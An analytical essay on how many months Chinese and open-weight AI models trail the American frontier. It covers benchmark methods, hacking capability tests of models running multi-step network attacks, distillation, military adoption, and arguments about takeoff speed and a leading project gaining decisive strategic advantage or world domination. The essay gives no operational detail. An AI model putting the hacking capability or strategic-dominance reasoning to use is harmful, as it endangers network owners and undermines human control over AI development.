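Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model then available and finding the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In April 2024 the best Chinese model was still below GPT-4, so the lag was 13 months, counted from the day before GPT-4's release. Once a Chinese model passed GPT-4, Epoch counted only from the day an American company had improved on GPT-4. The lag therefore grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model and drops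 when one appears. Between 2023 and the end of 2025 it ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged 7.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, instead measures the lag on the day each open-weight model is released. Raschka looks back to the first closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. An average over all days will usually be longer than an average over release days, because the lag grows between releases.

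Small differences in score can also change a lag by months. Suppose a leader releases model A in January and a better model B in May, and a follower releases a model in July that scores about the same as A. On Epoch AI's daily count, if the follower's model scores slightly below A, the leader passed that score in January, and the lag is six months. If it scores slightly above A, the leader passed that score in May, and the lag is two months. The difference in score may be smaller than the benchmarks' margin of error.

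In May 2026 Epoch AI accounted for this by resampling its benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. By this lenient standard, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would have been six if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher.

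### Why the figures differ

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. Analysts disagree about how long open-weight models took to match it. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and Raschka gives its lag as 130 days, the time between the two releases. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found R1 about 12 points short on the firm's own set of benchmarks. It counted the gap as closed only when DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. Open-weight models had still not caught up after 11 months on the tasks examined in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*.

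These answers differ mostly because the tests differ, and one important difference is whether developers could see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it, which gave about 110 usable intervals. The lag in 2026 was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

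The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them to public tests, intentionally or not. The closed developers have more paying customers, so they see more real work and depend less on benchmark scores to attract attention. If that is right, the lag on real work may be longer than even the private benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a small piece of supporting evidence. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

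But biases in testing may explain some of the lag on private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models cross its thresholds early. When testers try more closed models than open ones, closed models also have more chances of a lucky high score. These biases all lengthen the measured lag, so the true lag on private tests could be below eight months.

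The table gives the main general measurements.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
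| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |

The three-month and seven-month averages in the first two rows cover nearly the same years, but they differ partly because the best open-weight models of 2023 and early 2024 were often not Chinese. The LessWrong analysis found a notably larger lag for Chinese models than for open-weight models overall before Meta, an American company, released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and almost no difference afterward.

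### Whether the lag has a trend

No trend shows up on every index. Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim for a shrinking lag. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, because developers eventually get near-perfect scores on any test. In each era one company takes the lead and the others work out how it did so. Open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they needed 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but these figures show a drop of 29 to 44 percent. Three eras are also very few points for a trend, especially when each depends on the choice of a starting model.

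The lag has also fallen on the main Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 reached the level of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and was between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. However, the LessWrong analysis finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025, one month after that peak, and has grown since.

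In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag on the same index and found that it reached zero on that date. He did not take this very seriously, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, using a related index from the same firm. Raschka's figures for earlier releases do not fall steadily either: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026.

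China's lag appears to have moved between about two and ten months since mid-2024, depending on the test, without a clear direction. The only large fall was from the 14 months China took to pass GPT-4, and the lag has not declined steadily since. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and no Chinese model passed it on Epoch AI's index until Kimi K2.5 scored just above it in January 2026, nine months later.

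A constant lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that favours open models, estimates the lag from data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The formula is

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths)

The closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months and was 1.74 times that of the open-weight models. That is a lead of about 0.8 doublings, or 4.4 months. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks more than twice as long. In Mozilla's data, task length doubled faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

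These lags all measure how far others trail the American industry as a whole. The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of each other that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index, a spread smaller than the margin of error for any one of them. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI or Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. Rivals catch up with a leading American company within weeks, while the United States as a whole leads by several months.

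### Cyber capability

Most benchmarks test abilities with no direct military use, such as solving mathematics problems. Hacking tests are the closest thing to a military test that outsiders publish, because armed forces and intelligence services break into computer networks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight models with the frontier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI used 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and a smaller number of simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a long attack without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as Anthropic's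 Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attack it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. None of the networks had defenders fighting back, so the tests cannot show how either model would do against a well-guarded target. But the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results in its own tests. It found that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. Overall, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older. In its full report, CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in hacking than the strongest closed American models.

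In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

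Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ by a month or two. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, compared its score on a hacking index with the earlier scores of closed models and estimated a lag of six or seven months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated attack programs on its own, and that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind five months later. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open release as dangerous, but five months is plausible because crossing the same threshold is easier than matching a score. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the change from AISI's estimate of four to seven months in July to Epoch AI's six or seven in October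 does not mean that the lag grew.

Open weights also spread a capability much more widely than a rival's copy of a weapon usually does. Most states were no closer to having an atomic bomb after the Soviet Union tested one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall it. Anthropic, by contrast, had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Users with only consumer graphics cards do not have to wait long for similar capabilities either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on such cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

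### What the lags leave out

Outsiders can score only the models they can use. GPT-4, according to Cloutier and colleagues, finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. The lag that matters to a government with access to a company's unreleased models is therefore

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

For GPT-4, the 14-month lag between releases becomes a lag of about 21 months between finished models, minus however long the Chinese developer held back its own model. Leaders may now release models sooner after training. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, if training ended in mid-February 2026. If delays have shortened while the measured lag between releases has stayed the same, the lag between finished models has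 shrunk. Companies do not usually publish the dates needed to check this.

Benchmarks also measure what one copy of a model can do, not how many copies its owner can run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If two developers' models were equally capable and cost the same to run, the one with a tenth of the computing power could do about a tenth of the work. Lower running costs offset some of this gap. A long hacking run in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

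A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model is useful. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it. Kimi K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and looked level with the American leaders on headline benchmarks, but scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* disputes that result. Raschka's method put the model 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

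### What keeps followers close

A follower can learn a lot just from knowing that something works, as physicists did from Hiroshima. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1, but several other developers had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less computing power. A small academic team also had limited public information when it came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

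Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers or gossip. But people and ideas move toward the leading companies too. Those companies read what DeepSeek publishes, and they can usually pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

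Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. The developer sends many prompts to that model and trains its own model on the answers, without needing to steal the weights or know how the stronger model was built. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

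It is hard to measure how much computing power distillation saves. Epoch AI thinks it may let a developer reach similar general ability with several times less computing power, and with far less on narrow subjects such as school mathematics. It cites Olmo 3 as one upper bound. This open model beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, using a process that included distillation.

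### What holds them back

Epoch AI doubts that any of this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Developers use computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs. Leaders can also test more ideas at full scale, which may be why companies with plenty of computing power developed the modern language model and the first reasoning models.

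Distillation has limits. It cannot transfer all of a large model's knowledge to a small one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, while models distilled from it scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. Distilled models also tend to do better on particular benchmarks than in general use. Training a model to carry out long tasks takes a great deal of trial and error, for which the follower has to pay. A leader can also limit who uses its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, leaving followers to learn from an older one.

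Even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release might need about three months to train its own, while the leader moved on. Similarly, stealing a weapon's design can shorten the lag in copying it only to the time needed for production. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days behind Fable 5.1 is shorter than three months, so Moonshot had presumably done most of the work before Fable 5.1 came out. It had probably learned from earlier models, its own and other companies', rather than waiting for each American release to start.

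Chinese developers' shortage of computing power may get worse, partly because of export controls on chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, and was less certain about what would happen after that. Raschka's estimate of three months and Barry's of six to seven, from the following autumn, are consistent with this forecast, though they cover less than a year of it. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

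## Whether the historical trend implies AI leads of months

AI lags of a few months look like the natural next step to anyone who thinks military leads have shrunk from centuries to years. Written out, the argument from history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals have been catching up with new military technology in less and less time.
2. Trade, published science, commercial industry and espionage caused this, and all four still operate.
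3. They affect AI in the same way.
4. AI leads will therefore be short, probably a matter of months.

AI leads are short at the moment, but the historical trend is a poor reason to expect short leads. Catch-up times have clearly fallen only between societies that once had little contact. Between industrial rivals, the typical lead has stayed at about two and a half years since 1860, and the American lead in stealth fighters lasted much longer. The United States and China are industrial rivals, so a forecaster relying on this record would have predicted AI leads of years, not months.

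The time needed to make the technology explains the short AI lags better than a trend does. The Soviet Union took four years to build an atomic bomb and China took about twenty to build a stealth fighter, while a developer that already knows how to build an AI model may need only about three months to train it. On this explanation, AI leads would lengthen if training came to take a year or needed equipment that only one side could get.

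Some of the supposed causes of faster diffusion have also weakened. The United States refuses to sell China its best chips, and American companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the make-up of its training data, while its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither. But commercial competition still spreads AI quickly, and distillation is a powerful new channel. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic cited distillation when it called for tighter export controls.

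### Rifle, stealth fighter or atomic bomb

A trained AI model is easier to copy than a rifle. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters fit on one hard drive, and a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. France, by contrast, still had to manufacture a million Chassepot rifles. Horowitz's worry that military technology might become "lootable" applies more to model weights than to almost any weapon.

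Developing the next model is more like developing a stealth fighter. It takes large teams, expensive experiments and a lot of unpublished knowledge about what fails. Followers have still caught up within months, probably for two reasons. They can learn much more by distilling a model than by examining a finished turbine blade. A slightly worse model is also useful for nearly everything the best one does, whereas small flaws can spoil an aircraft's stealth. The comparison with stealth is closer when two systems compete directly, as when one model attacks a network that another is defending.

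Computing power is to AI roughly what uranium and plutonium were to the atomic bomb, a scarce ingredient that governments guard. But theft would save more time with AI than it did with the bomb. Klaus Fuchs could pass on a bomb design but not the plutonium to build it. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and could run it on any suitable chips, so the lag would drop to almost nothing until the leader trained its next model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that China could probably steal the training recipe for a very advanced model built in the near future, and maybe the weights too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that security experts at the big AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably got in already. His account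 is second-hand and doesn't indicate what anyone took.

A rival can therefore get a recent model cheaply, but building the next one is harder, and running as many copies as the leader does is harder still.

### Owning a model and using it in war

A state that has a frontier model does not automatically have a stronger army. Horowitz argued in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a military's capacity to adopt an innovation, which he calls adoption capacity, depends on money and organisational capital, the ability to change how it works. The money needed depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. He judges organisational capital by how narrowly an organisation defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is.

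Aircraft carriers are his clearest case of a weapon that demands both. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but Japan and the United States worked out how to fight with groups of carriers, and other countries saw in the Pacific war what such groups could do. Several navies have bought carriers since then, but none has matched the American ability to use them. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs very little but still forces a group to reorganise. Newer militant groups adopted it, while older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not.

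AI probably falls between these cases. Commercial companies pay for the development and sell access cheaply, so most states will be able to afford good models. Reorganising is harder, since units have to share data, officers have to learn when to trust the output, and staffs have to give up decades-old routines. Horowitz's theory implies that many militaries will soon have good models but few will benefit much from them.

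The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks technologies with many uses, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, shift power to the country that spreads them most widely, which need not be the country that makes the breakthroughs. Before 1914 Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this to America training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread new machinery through many industries over decades. If AI follows the same course, a lead of several months in the best model will matter much less than the number of people who can put AI to use. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it.

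The record of the armed forces in 2025 and 2026 supports the distinction between access and use. They now get access to commercial AI quickly. In December 2025 the US defence department opened GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots to about three million staff, and more than a million people had used it within about two months. A strategy memo of January 2026 required the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. In China, the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's software in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and Reuters later found a dozen army procurement notices from that year that named DeepSeek. Tenders and trade-show vehicles are evidence of interest, but they are little evidence of what Chinese units can do.

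Changing how a unit fights has taken longer than buying the software. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 American soldiers using Maven, a system that helps find and choose targets, could match a cell that had needed some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven began in 2017, and the soldiers had spent several years revising the software and their own routines with its engineers during exercises. NATO bought a version in 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, but it could not buy that practice.

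The AI that matters most at the front in Ukraine is software that runs on small, cheap chips, not frontier AI. In a 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar found that software guiding drones over the last stretch to their targets raised their success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A lead in this software depends on battlefield data and production, and a state could have one while being a year behind in large models.

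### When a lead becomes decisive

A lead of a few months might still matter enormously if AI improved fast enough in that time. Nick Bostrom calls an advantage decisive if it would enable the leading project to "achieve complete world domination". He compares the project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If rivals are typically a few months to a few years behind, a takeoff of days or weeks would be over before the next project began its own. In a takeoff of decades, several projects would stay close together. In a takeoff of months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

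Bostrom expects a fast or medium takeoff because of a simple relation:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

Bostrom thinks the effort put into improving AI will rise once AI approaches human level, because success attracts investment. He expects it to rise faster after the "crossover", when most of the effort comes from the AI itself. He also thinks improvement is likely to become less difficult, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for a reading group on his book. If effort quadrupled while difficulty halved, improvement would be eight times as fast. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's case for decisive advantage rests mainly on this rapid takeoff, which it considers unlikely.

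Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another discussion in that reading group, that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to produce even a modest fraction of the world's output. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and one that spent $50 billion would need only a 200-fold gain to produce the same amount. Christiano also thought an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize anyone else's, but he accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump could be decisive.

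The American atomic monopoly is the closest historical test, and it did not lead to domination. One participant in the reading group thought that the United States could have won control by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. The size of the American arsenal supports the second view. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later, when Stalin blockaded Berlin despite the monopoly. By the time the arsenal was large, the Soviet Union had the bomb too. A short lead can win a campaign, as Germany's did in France in 1940, but only if the new weapon is available in quantity before the lead ends.

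### What faster research does to a lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might gain such an advantage even without a sudden jump. He assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one great power could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is that much faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

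He thought a company could keep such a lead by using everyone's published discoveries, hiding its own, and living on investors' money for several years. Spies would be a problem, but he expected leaks to become only slightly more common, because people and institutions would not speed up along with the research. In his example, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates to 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers give 5 to 50 years, so six months would equal his 30-year threshold only if progress were 60 times as fast.

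The arithmetic is easier to follow with a smaller speed-up. Suppose AI triples the leader's research speed and the follower is six months behind. During the next six months the leader does 18 months of work at the old pace. Then the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up, and triples its own speed. It remains six months behind, but six months now contains 18 months of old-pace work. In general,

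gap in old-pace work = lag × research speed

In the 18 months between GPT-4 and o1-preview, AI went from answering at once to reasoning through a problem before answering, so an 18-month gap is large.

These results depend on when the follower speeds up. The table shows the result one year after the leader's speed triples, for an initial lag of six months.

| What the follower does | Lag after a year | Gap in old-pace work |
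|---|---|---|
| Triples its speed when it reaches the leader's earlier level | 6 months | 18 months |
| Triples its speed at the same moment as the leader | 2 months | 6 months |
| Never speeds up | 10 months | 30 months |

Kokotajlo later found that he had confused these two ways of measuring a lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compared the projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Discoveries that everyone can use act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and if most progress comes from them, the gap in seconds shrinks. For a project that produced only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He recommended against including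 the 2019 essay in a collection of the forum's best work, but he still thought a company doing 30 percent of the important research might gain a decisive advantage, perhaps by winning control of its own government.

Today's AI industry has features of all three rows. Followers can use open-weight models only months behind the best as research assistants, and they can gain some of the leader's progress through distillation. Both move the outcome toward the shorter lag. But followers with a tenth of the leader's computing power can't run as many AI researchers or experiments, which moves the outcome toward the longer one.

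### Why a larger gap may not become power

Theft would undo the leader's advantage most directly, since a follower with the leader's weights gets its research speed too. Rivals might also resort to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with cyberattacks, and with strikes on data centres if those failed. A government has the strongest reason to attack when it thinks the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage. But six months is a short time in which to detect a secret project and decide to bomb a nuclear-armed state.

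Computing power limits the speed-up itself. AI can write code and suggest ideas quickly, but it has to wait for experiments to run. If AI makes a share p of research work m times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/m)

Tripling the speed of half the work makes research as a whole only 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, that part would have to be at least two-thirds of the work for research to triple in speed. Better AI could run fewer and better-chosen experiments, though, so that share is not fixed.

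Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform such institutions and do not treat the delays as permanent. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Two of the three had made the argument at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

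Armies have the same kind of delay, as the years of work with Maven show. The delay is shortest in hacking, because an attack program needs no factory and little reorganisation. A five-month lead there could let the leader break into many networks before defenders found the flaws. It could also let the leader's side repair its software first, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. For most other military purposes, an AI lead is useful only if it lasts long enough for people to build something and learn to use it, unless the AI becomes able to do that work too.

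### Forecasts for 2027

Some forecasters expect AI to reach that point soon. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They defined this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

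Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. At that speed, a four-month lag would cover about seven months of progress at the old pace. METR would not have been surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

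Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. Most of their methods now place the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. These methods share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but a surprise of that size is a good reason to take a fast takeoff seriously.

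Bostrom's comparison between lead and takeoff applies to these forecasts. If the leading company went from a superhuman AI researcher to AI better than top experts in less time than its rivals' lag, it would have both while its rivals still depended on human researchers. Rivals lag by three to ten months, depending on the measure, so this is possible under the forecasts.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

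Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow this process but opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait of its own.

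Two analyses estimate the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence. The table gives their results.

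| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In Lifland's modelling, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay overall progress by only two or three days.

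If Chinese developers kept to their own pace without waiting, a two-month delay would use up two-thirds of a three-month lead, or about a quarter of an eight-month one. A delay of 126 days by the time of superintelligence would use up all of a three-month lead and about half of an eight-month one. These comparisons are rough. Companies have stronger models than those on sale, so the real lead may be longer, and slower American progress would leave followers less to distil. But if a company could sell a new model during the wait, Chinese developers could learn from it before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it. The wait would also have to apply to all American companies, because they release comparable models within weeks of one another, and one that waited 60 days alone would probably fall behind its domestic rivals.

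The wait would also lengthen the takeoff. On Lifland's figures, it delays the second milestone by one and a half to three months more than it delays the first, which would give followers more time to reach the first before the leader reached the second. The leading company would then be less likely to gain a decisive advantage.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as saying that the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back. The measured lags roughly support this for a wait of 60 days, though the shortest lag is less than that. In September Amodei hoped for more time, writing that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much. A one-year delay would be longer than any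 lag measured since 2024. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary and that the United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China.
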